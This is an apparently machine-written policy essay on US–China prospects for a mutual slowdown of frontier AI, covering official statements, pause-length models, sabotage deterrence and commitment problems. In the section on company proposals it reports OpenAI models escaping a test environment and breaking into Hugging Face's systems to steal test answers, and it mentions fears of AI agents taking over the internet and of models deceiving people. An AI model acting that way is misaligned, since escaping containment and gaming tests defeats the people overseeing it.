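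Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, so China's response to him was not a rejection of mutual restraint. He said that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, and in the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He also had no authority to offer American restraint. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown that same weekend.

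Chinese commentators focused on this combination. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst, told the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Two days later the newspaper published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made a similar point more mildly to Castillo and Chan. She asked what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China to work with it on frontier safety while restricting China's access to compute.

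State media show which arguments the government wants people to hear. Even the *Global Times*, a particularly combative state newspaper, has published an argument for restraint. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reported Chinese experts' view that the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks. The newspaper used this view to criticise American competition and did not suggest that China should slow down.

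The tone changed after Xi met Trump in Washington later that month. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, told *Newsweek* that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together instead of running an arms race. But *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) also quotes him describing the relationship as a race in which each country keeps catching up with the other. A government that expected the race to end in catastrophe would probably not describe it that way.

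### Scientists on both sides

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has made the clearest Chinese argument for holding back. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he told a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that it would be better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. He argued that small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could be catastrophic. He thinks the current method of aligning models, training them on human feedback, will probably fail with a system smarter than the people giving the feedback.

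*China Daily* added that the views were not necessarily its own. A Chinese scientist was able to make this case in the official press, which would be unlikely if the party had forbidden it, but that doesn't mean the party agrees. Zeng also said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Under that principle, the United States, as the leader, would have at least as great a duty as China.

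Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has also warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and has called for attention to existential risks. He and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, as does Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as a formal platform for experts who already had strong connections to the government. These scientists can get their concerns heard, but that doesn't prove leaders have accepted their conclusions.

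Other scientists who hold official posts disagree. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, responded to new essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "Development is paramount," he said, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace. He described AI as a human-built engineering system that can be made safe as civil aviation was, with strict rules and continuing innovation.

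Gao's one exception was to restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. A strict version of this rule might prevent an intelligence explosion while leaving the rest of the industry alone. It would also resemble Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Knowing when the rule should apply is difficult. Xue, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. If he is right, regulators would have to stop the work before it produced such a system, and Gao's narrow exception would start to look like the general slowdown Gao opposes. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, sees the forum as important because China's research establishment has now replied to American companies in detail.

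### What China is building

Chinese investment suggests continued competition. Ng and Chan report that China's plan for the years to 2030 prioritizes frontier technologies, including AI. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference at which Xi warned about loss of control. That same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help pace the industry. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Hajdari (2026) finds no sign that Beijing wants to slow down too. She also cites industry observers who say many Chinese companies lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability.

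The open-model strategy is especially hard to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Schaefer says Beijing accepts this because cheap open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She expects Beijing to keep pursuing the strategy for now despite the safety concerns.

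Publishing open models is more consistent with a government that regards the extreme risks as manageable or distant than with one that urgently wants everyone to stop. Today's open models are not superintelligent, though, and a government could publish them while planning to stop short of something far more capable.

### Why a follower might distrust the offer

A freeze could still suit China if it expects to lose the race, but the United States would keep its better models and most of the world's AI chips. That would give the United States the advantage if the agreement collapsed. A common ceiling would appeal more to Beijing because it would let China catch up before it had to stop.

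Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He said Beijing considers AI a capability central to its sovereignty.

Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy, connects China's distrust of agreements with stronger powers to the memory of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on it in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Chinese schoolchildren learn about these treaties as part of a "century of humiliation". A proposal that asks China to give up a strategic technology while the United States is ahead could easily remind Chinese officials of these treaties, even if its terms were fair.

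Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, encountered a version of this distrust in Beijing in 2026. He had remarked that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to work their way towards coordination on nuclear weapons. He writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the reply was "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

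Beall does not name the speaker or explain the remark. The speaker may have meant that the Soviet Union negotiated arms control with the United States and still lost the Cold War, so such agreements do little to protect a weaker rival. If a Chinese official believes this, the belief could affect a negotiation even if it is wrong. Historians could object that the Soviet Union collapsed mainly for other reasons, and that it would have spent even more on weapons without arms control.

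Beall's other observations are more encouraging. The Chinese advisers, laboratory directors and strategists he met complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting compute abroad and about blacklisted companies. They then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. He thought many of them understood that a dangerous AI system from either country would threaten both. Beall favours tight export controls with cooperation on only a few extreme risks, so he had a reason to notice support for a narrow deal. Still, the order of the complaints suggests what China would ask for in return for restraint.

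### Which fear is stronger?

There is much better evidence that Chinese policy is driven by fear of domination than by fear of losing control of AI. Xi, the ministries and state media complain about American attempts to hold China back, and China is spending heavily to depend less on American technology. China mostly fears being cut off from chips, markets and influence, with some concern about military AI. Neither the officials nor state media describe an American superintelligence that would leave China powerless, although Delaney's case for sabotage depends on China expecting one.

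Fear of losing control of AI is real in China and has grown since 2025. It is strongest among some scientists and in TC260's technical work, and it reached Xi's public speeches in July 2026. So far it supports testing, monitoring and incident reporting, and perhaps a limit on AI systems that rewrite themselves. There is little evidence that it would lead China to accept a general halt.

Public statements require little sacrifice from Beijing and can't rule out a greater willingness in private. A government that wanted an American slowdown would have reason to hide how much it would give up for one, and Mao left the possibility open by refusing to say no. Lu also allows that the new language on safety may be opportunistic, since China needs to take shared concerns seriously if it wants to lead on global rules.

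China would give up more if it stopped publishing its strongest models, because it would lose some of the influence that open models bring. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its strongest models, but she can't tell whether the motive is concern about uncontrollable AI or a wish to keep foreigners from getting Chinese technology.

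## What would make the US accept a slowdown?

The most common American objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Chinese restraint would address that objection, but only a president who already wanted extra time would value that restraint. Such a president would ask how much time the US could have without China's help.

### How long could the United States pause alone?

One way to estimate this is to use Gan's model, in which the follower advances partly by copying the leader, which economists call diffusion. With his numbers, copying closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. If the leader halts, the follower has to cover the last stretch almost entirely through its own research.

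How much this delays the follower depends on how much it was copying. Let L be the leader's lead in months, and let s be the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research runs at a constant speed, the number of months it needs to catch up is

T = L × [−ln(1 − s)] / s

If the lead is six months and the share is 80 percent, T is about twelve months. The share is slightly higher in Gan's full model, where research speeds up as compute grows and AI improves.

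The share depends heavily on the size of the lead. Gan took his inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch a halted United States. The group reasons that much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The formula implies that China gets 94 percent of its progress this way if the lead is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight.

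Scher and colleagues expect China to catch up in about six months, which is what the formula gives for a follower that starts six months behind and copies nothing. Such a follower would keep the same speed after the leader stopped, so catching up would take as long as the lead. Analysts who agree about how far behind China is can therefore still disagree by a factor of two about how long the United States could pause.

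The newsletter essay *America First* describes a simplified picture in which American companies advance the frontier, and Chinese companies train on the American models' outputs and soon release open models. A country that relies on the leader's models in this way might keep up but be unable to take the lead when the leader slows down.

The formula gives these results for a leader that is six months ahead and wants to pause for two years:

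| Share of follower's progress copied from leader | Months the leader could pause alone | Months the follower's restraint would add |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| 80% | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| 90% | 15.4 | 8.6 |
| 95% | 18.9 | 5.1 |

China's promise of restraint is worth more to the US if China relies on its own research rather than American ideas, and if it has more compute. In Gan's full model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up 4.4 months into a pause, so almost twenty months of a two-year pause would depend on the follower's restraint.

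A serious difficulty for the trade is that a weak follower, which would probably lose the race, has the most to gain from a freeze but the least to offer in return. If China became strong enough for its promise to be very valuable to the US, it would also have a better chance of winning and less reason to make the promise.

### What Chinese restraint would add

Gan also calculates how pauses would affect the risk of catastrophe. He studies the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, which lasts 18 months if the leader goes at full speed. The AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for the risk during this period is 75 percent, and Gan's is 80 percent with two countries racing. These inputs are very pessimistic, so the comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages.

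If the leader pauses alone for twelve months and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. If the follower also pauses for those twelve months, the risk falls to 27 percent. The follower's cooperation helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent. On these figures, the United States could get most of the safety benefit without a deal.

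That result depends on Gan's generous assumption that the first country to reach the expert-level milestone ends the danger from the other country's project as well as its own, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the slower project stays dangerous until it is finished, a twelve-month American pause leaves the risk at 94 percent, and a two-year mutual pause leaves it at 79 percent.

China's safety research would then matter more than its willingness to pause. If Chinese safety research were as productive as American research, the risk after a twelve-month American pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. If China kept its slower programme but adopted half of America's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. The United States might gain more by sharing its safety research with China than by getting China to pause for two years, and China would have to give up much less.

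Chinese restraint has other benefits that the risk figures don't include. If the United States paused alone for the full twelve months, it would have no lead left at the end. Gan's model implies that it would soon pull ahead again, because at equal capability its research would run more than seven times as fast as China's, but a president would have to trust that forecast while watching the lead disappear. A mutual pause would preserve the lead, which matters a great deal to a government that fears Chinese domination.

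A promise is also worth little if it rules out something the other side wasn't going to do. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and mainly want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors. If that is right, China could promise not to build superintelligence without giving up much. The US would be slowing down in exchange for reassurance, which could still be valuable, since many American officials believe that China is racing for AGI.

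### Slow down first, or keep up the pressure?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because China copies so much.

The AI Futures Project adds that China might follow the American example because it also wants AI to be safe, and that American regulators would gain experience they could use in a later agreement. If China sped up instead, the United States could relax its limits and use its remaining lead. The group also worries that if American companies race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately, because the companies cannot yet protect their systems from a foreign government. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters.

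The danger is that China would accept the American slowdown and offer nothing in return. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this happens when the leader is so far ahead that it pauses regardless of what the follower does. The AI Futures Project's plan partly avoids this, because the American limits would loosen if China accelerated. But that threat works only if China believes it, and after a year of waiting the United States would have a much smaller lead to protect.

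The choice of domestic rules also matters. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk, under which outside assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is and the government sets a maximum. It also suggests requiring companies to use most of their compute to serve customers and some of it for safety, or letting them do AI research only with older models. Gan tests versions of all three rules against a follower that keeps racing.

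| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | Percentage points from the follower's project |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 13 |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 |
| AI research only with older models | 87% | 36 |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 47 |

If the leader were the only country developing AI, the risk cap would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. If a follower is racing, the cap makes the outcome worse than no slowdown. It slows development mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up by building systems that are just as powerful and less safe. The compute rule spreads the delay over the whole period.

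The AI Futures Project prefers a late delay for good reason, since safety researchers can learn more from more capable systems. Gan's result suggests that a late delay depends on China's cooperation much more than an early one does. So an American government that wanted to go carefully through the last and most dangerous stage would have a stronger reason to offer something in exchange for Chinese restraint.

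Supporters of export controls would rather get the extra time by holding China back. Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic, who criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most important factor the United States can control in whether China closes the gap (Chhabra, 2025). In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies are already in a strong position and mainly need to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Each month added to the lead would let the United States pause for another month without having to trust anyone.

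Gan estimates that this approach would achieve modest gains. In his model, chip restrictions slow the follower's own research by a quarter, which lengthens the longest possible American pause from 12 to 13.5 months. Better security at American companies halves diffusion, which lengthens the pause to 15.2 months and lowers the risk from 29 to 18 percent. A two-year mutual pause would lower the risk to 7 percent. He assumes that the follower is already six months behind when the controls begin to affect it. Controls that had been in force for several years might widen the lead itself, and McGuire hopes it could reach 18 or 24 months.

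Export controls also make a trade harder to arrange. They were the first complaint Beall heard from Chinese advisers and laboratory directors, so China would probably ask the United States to relax them in exchange for slowing down. Washington would then give up some of the pressure that makes a pause safe for the United States. It could instead offer to slow down while keeping the controls, but Chinese commentators rejected that combination when Amodei proposed it.

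The purpose behind the chip controls is another obstacle. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the US came to use chips to slow China, on the theory that both countries were racing to AGI and the US had to get there first. Officials who hold that theory want a lead so that they can win the race. Others, such as the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want the same controls in order to extend the American lead and gain time. The institute also recommends a government programme to develop ways of verifying limits on AI. A government that followed this advice would be better prepared for a deal even while it was holding China back.

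### What the Trump administration wants

President Trump has given little sign that he wants extra time. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*), and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

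Chinese restraint would answer Trump's objection if he opposes a slowdown because it would let China win, but if he doesn't believe AI is dangerous, he has nothing to gain from a slowdown even when China joins it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, finds both attitudes in the administration, which sees leadership in AI as central to its competition with China and dismisses AI companies' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving.

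Trump also described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media were calling the same proposal an American strategy of containment. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) concludes that these opposing accusations left little common ground. A serious offer from Beijing could weaken Trump's suspicion, because China would be giving something up, or strengthen it, because he might ask why China wanted the United States to slow down.

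The administration's actions have been more cautious than its words. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes how this pushed the administration into the unfamiliar role of gatekeeper. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late July, officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model, and Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

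These measures held back model releases but did not stop companies from building stronger models. Still, they show that the administration will interfere with leading American companies, and set them back somewhat, when it sees a threat to national security. Garekar thinks major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident. Given this record, an incident that exposed American networks or military systems would probably do more to change the president's mind than further warnings about superintelligence.

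### What the companies have asked for

The heads of the leading companies are much more willing to slow down than the president is, provided that everyone else does too. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide slowdown that would let companies check that their rivals had stopped and prevent anyone from secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Without this, Anthropic said, the least cautious developers would catch up (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

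In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

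They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. The statement therefore supports preparing for a trade with China more clearly than it supports making one now. Altman went slightly further and, according to Axios, said he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

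*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, was the first detailed plan from the head of a leading company. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators.

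Amodei writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and he wants the United States to keep its lead throughout. In Gan's model, the United States could gain one year on its own, but doing so would use up its whole lead. A second year would require either Chinese restraint or a much larger lead. Amodei proposes to pursue both, which explains why he asks for both cooperation with China and restrictions on it in the same essay.

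OpenAI's leaders made a more specific proposal on 30 November. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Using perplexity could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because this can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction.

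The two companies now seem to disagree more about how to measure a limit than about whether to have one. But if only American companies accepted a limit, the United States would still be a leader pausing alone while Chinese companies kept advancing.

The companies' motives are open to doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the American race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A freeze favours the leading company for the same reason it favours the leading country. Karpf does not think the industry should regulate itself. OpenAI's leaders have accepted part of this criticism, at least on paper. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI says that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that the choice belongs to democratic governments.

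### Who would have to agree at home

The president matters most, because only he can negotiate with Xi. The AI Futures Project also thinks the government could, with almost no preparation, order American companies to pause. Some measures might need Congress, such as creating a new agency that can compel audits. A law would also make an American promise more believable to China, since the next president could easily reverse an order.

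Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. A few members want it to do more. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that Representative Ted Lieu linked the employees' statement to his proposal for an AI kill switch. According to the same article, the administration has argued that international AI governance would hold the United States back against China, though its position may be softening as AI models find and exploit real security flaws. Lawmakers who accept the administration's argument could change their minds if China offered to slow down too.

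Public opinion might push the US toward a slowdown. Roussel and colleagues cite polls as evidence that Americans increasingly fear losing control of AI. But this fear doesn't show what voters would accept from China. Some people who want AI companies to slow down might oppose doing so as part of a bargain with Beijing, while others might support a slowdown only if China joined it. Pollsters would have to ask about a slowdown both with and without a Chinese commitment to measure how much Chinese restraint is worth politically.

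Investors would have the most to lose. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that these shares make up a third of the country's wealth. If a slowdown caused share prices to fall, many households would lose money, as would the companies that make chips and build data centres. Anthropic has been preparing to offer its shares, with talk of a market worth $30 trillion.

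The losses would depend on how the government slowed development. Under the AI Futures Project's compute rule, companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers, so they could keep selling the models they already had. But share prices reflect what investors expect AI to become, so a company can lose much of its value even while its sales are growing. To limit the political damage, the government would have to persuade investors that the pause would end.

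Competition law makes it risky for companies to arrange a slowdown among themselves. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed not to compete when they publicly supported slowing down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

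Even if the subscribers lose, the suit will probably make the companies' lawyers more careful about what executives say to one another. It is a much smaller obstacle to a deal between governments, because a company that obeys a legal limit has not conspired with its competitors. A trade with China would need such a limit anyway, since Beijing would have little reason to slow down in return for voluntary promises that American companies could withdraw.

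## How does a sabotage threat change the US incentive to negotiate?

A president who saw no danger in superintelligence might still slow down if he expected China to wreck American AI projects, because the threat would make racing less attractive. Whether he would then negotiate or fight back depends largely on what China promised to do if he stopped.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They argue that a great power would fear both loss of control and domination, and would disable a rival's project before it succeeded rather than wait to find out which danger was coming.

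A state trying to sabotage a rival's AI development would probably begin with spying, then interfere covertly with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks. If those failed, it might use military force against data centres, or threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that military attacks would be necessary. They also think defence is impractical, since a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

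They model MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower would have brought about its own destruction by launching a nuclear attack. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers and can hold back superintelligence "without lengthy treaty negotiations". They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, no government could check that the others had stopped, and states break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force.

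If each country can sabotage the other, the United States would rely on China's fear of American sabotage instead of a Chinese promise, so China wouldn't have to offer anything. The two countries would still have some things to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat gives a state leverage to demand inspections, which would help it avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services. They want governments to agree on what each level of escalation means and to leave their data centres unfortified. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, because countries that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspections and end it.

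### Delaney's estimate

Delaney considers a scenario in which the United States is building superintelligence and China tries to stop it. He breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow into a decisive advantage | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
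| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust the US to respect its sovereignty | China would fear retaliation |
| The US backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | American hawks might prevail |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. Delaney describes the steps as "largely independent", but he also writes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response, and that the United States might not race if it expected China to attack and itself to back down. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because each estimate already assumes the earlier steps, but the estimates should reflect these influences. If China attacks mainly when it has good reason to expect Washington to back down, Washington is more likely to back down in the cases where China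 attacks.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the United States would slow down because it believed the threat. China would then have no need to attack, and the second step would never happen. Delaney's conclusion covers threats as well as attacks, so if his other estimates are right, the chance that one or the other slows American AI should be higher than 25 percent.

The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. China's offer to slow down too could help most by reducing that chance. Delaney lists the offer among his reasons for expecting the United States to give way, but doesn't say how much it contributes to his 60 percent estimate. If the United States would back down 40 percent of the time without the offer and 80 percent of the time with it, the offer would double the chance that attacks lead to a slowdown,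 from 17 to 34 percent. It would also cut the chance of an attack that the United States resists from 25 to 8 percent.

### Why a threat needs a promise

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make an opponent act. A state trying to deter can wait for its opponent to cross a line, while a state trying to compel usually has to move first and set a deadline. It also has to specify how much compliance is enough, because "go back" leaves open how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear.

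Schelling noted that making an opponent stop something already under way resembles compellence, which is harder than deterrence. American companies are already building frontier AI, so a demand that they slow down would be of the harder kind. China could make its demand more like deterrence by telling the companies not to take a step they haven't yet taken, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. But Delaney thinks it would be unclear when they had taken even that step, because automation is likely to happen gradually.

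Both kinds of threat need an assurance that the opponent will be safe if it complies. Schelling points out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but gives him no choice to make. The assurance is harder to give in compellence, because a state that tells its opponent to retreat a mile must also persuade the opponent that it won't demand a second mile.

A slowdown adds a further difficulty because the United States would have to keep complying for years. Schelling thought a state demanding lasting good behaviour must have some pledge or hostage, or a threat it can renew. China could renew a threat of cyberattacks for as long as American data centres remained vulnerable. The threat would protect China if the United States cheated, but it would not stop China from using the pause to overtake the United States. China would have to hold back too to prevent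 that.

### What the offer is worth

Some invented numbers show how much the offer could matter. Suppose the American government values the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the US |
|---|---|
| Racing without sabotage | 60 |
| Mutual slowdown | 50 |
| Slowing down alone | 10 |
| Racing and suffering sabotage | −20 |

If q is the probability that racing leads to sabotage, racing is worth

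60 × (1 − q) − 20 × q = 60 − 80q

If China threatens sabotage and offers nothing, the alternative to racing is to slow down alone, which is worth 10. The United States prefers to slow down alone only if it thinks sabotage is more than 62.5 percent likely. If China also offers to slow down, the alternative is worth 50, and the United States prefers it to racing if it thinks sabotage is more than 12.5 percent likely. With the offer, the threat could be enough even if Washington thinks it is probably a bluff.

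In this example, the US would reject the offer without the threat because it values undisturbed racing more than a mutual slowdown. A president who feared loss of control might value undisturbed racing at less than 50, and he would accept the offer without any threat. A president keener to race would need a more convincing threat. If he valued undisturbed racing at 90, sabotage would have to be at least 36 percent likely for him to prefer a mutual slowdown to racing, and at least 73 percent likely for him to prefer slowing down alone. Trump's remarks about winning suggest that he is closer to the second president.

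So far the example assumes that China keeps its word. Suppose instead that Washington puts the probability of this at r, and expects to end up slowing down alone if China cheats. The deal is then worth 10 + 40r, and the United States prefers it to racing if

q > 0.625 − 0.5r

| Chance that China holds back | Sabotage must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
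| 75% | 25% |
| 100% | 12.5% |

Washington would also need to believe that slowing down would keep it safe from sabotage. Suppose the United States would lose the same 80 points in an attack whether or not it had slowed down. It would then prefer a reliable mutual slowdown to racing only if the slowdown reduced the chance of an attack by more than 12.5 percentage points. If China seemed 40 percent likely to attack a United States that raced and 35 percent likely to attack one that had slowed down, the United States would keep racing despite the serious danger.

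Threats may often fail for this reason. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that coercion by strong states works only about a third of the time. He argues that targets often refuse because they expect to be punished even if they comply. He calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma: the more believable a state makes its threat, the less believable its promise not to punish a target that complies.

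Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested a similar idea with a Chinese threat in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in a fictional crisis set in 2025. The United States faced a demand to recognise China's claim to islands administered by Japan, and a Chinese threat to put pressure on American forces in the region. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power there, and others that the United States was. They also read either that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

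When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable but its assurance less so. When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, they took the threat just as seriously but were about 13 percent less willing to resist. That was a drop of 0.29 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.18 for military superiority. Ordinary people's answers about islands may not predict how a president would think about superintelligence, but the experiment suggests that China could make its promises more believable without weakening its threats.

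How China makes the threat matters, because a threat that damages trust could fail. Suppose Washington thinks China is 80 percent likely to hold back. Sabotage then has to be more than 22.5 percent likely for the United States to be better off agreeing, so a threat that raises the perceived chance of sabotage to 30 percent should persuade it to agree. But if the same threat makes Washington think China is only 60 percent likely to hold back, the required level rises to 32.5 percent, and the United States should keep racing.

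### Promises that power can undo

Both governments would have good reason to distrust promises about superintelligence. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon explains why rational states sometimes fight when both would prefer a peaceful deal. One reason is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. Another is that the states cannot commit to keeping the deal.

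Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. In many games, players who expect to meet again cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

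The same problem could undermine the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues describe. A threat to accelerate discourages cheating only if the country making it can still catch up. If superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, a country might need to cheat successfully only once.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. States usually keep their promises partly because others would punish them if they didn't, but a state with a decisive advantage would not have to fear punishment. The post estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country gains such an advantage by building superintelligence alone. One remedy it suggests is a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Delaney discusses a similar idea, but doubts that the United States would want to limit itself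 this much. He also says a dominant United States might leave China alone because a confrontation would not be worth it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large and rapid shifts in power can make agreements break down even when neither side is bluffing. In one version of his model, a rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by D, and a war would destroy a fraction d of whatever the two states are fighting over. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state would rather fight now than wait when

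D × (1 − d) > d

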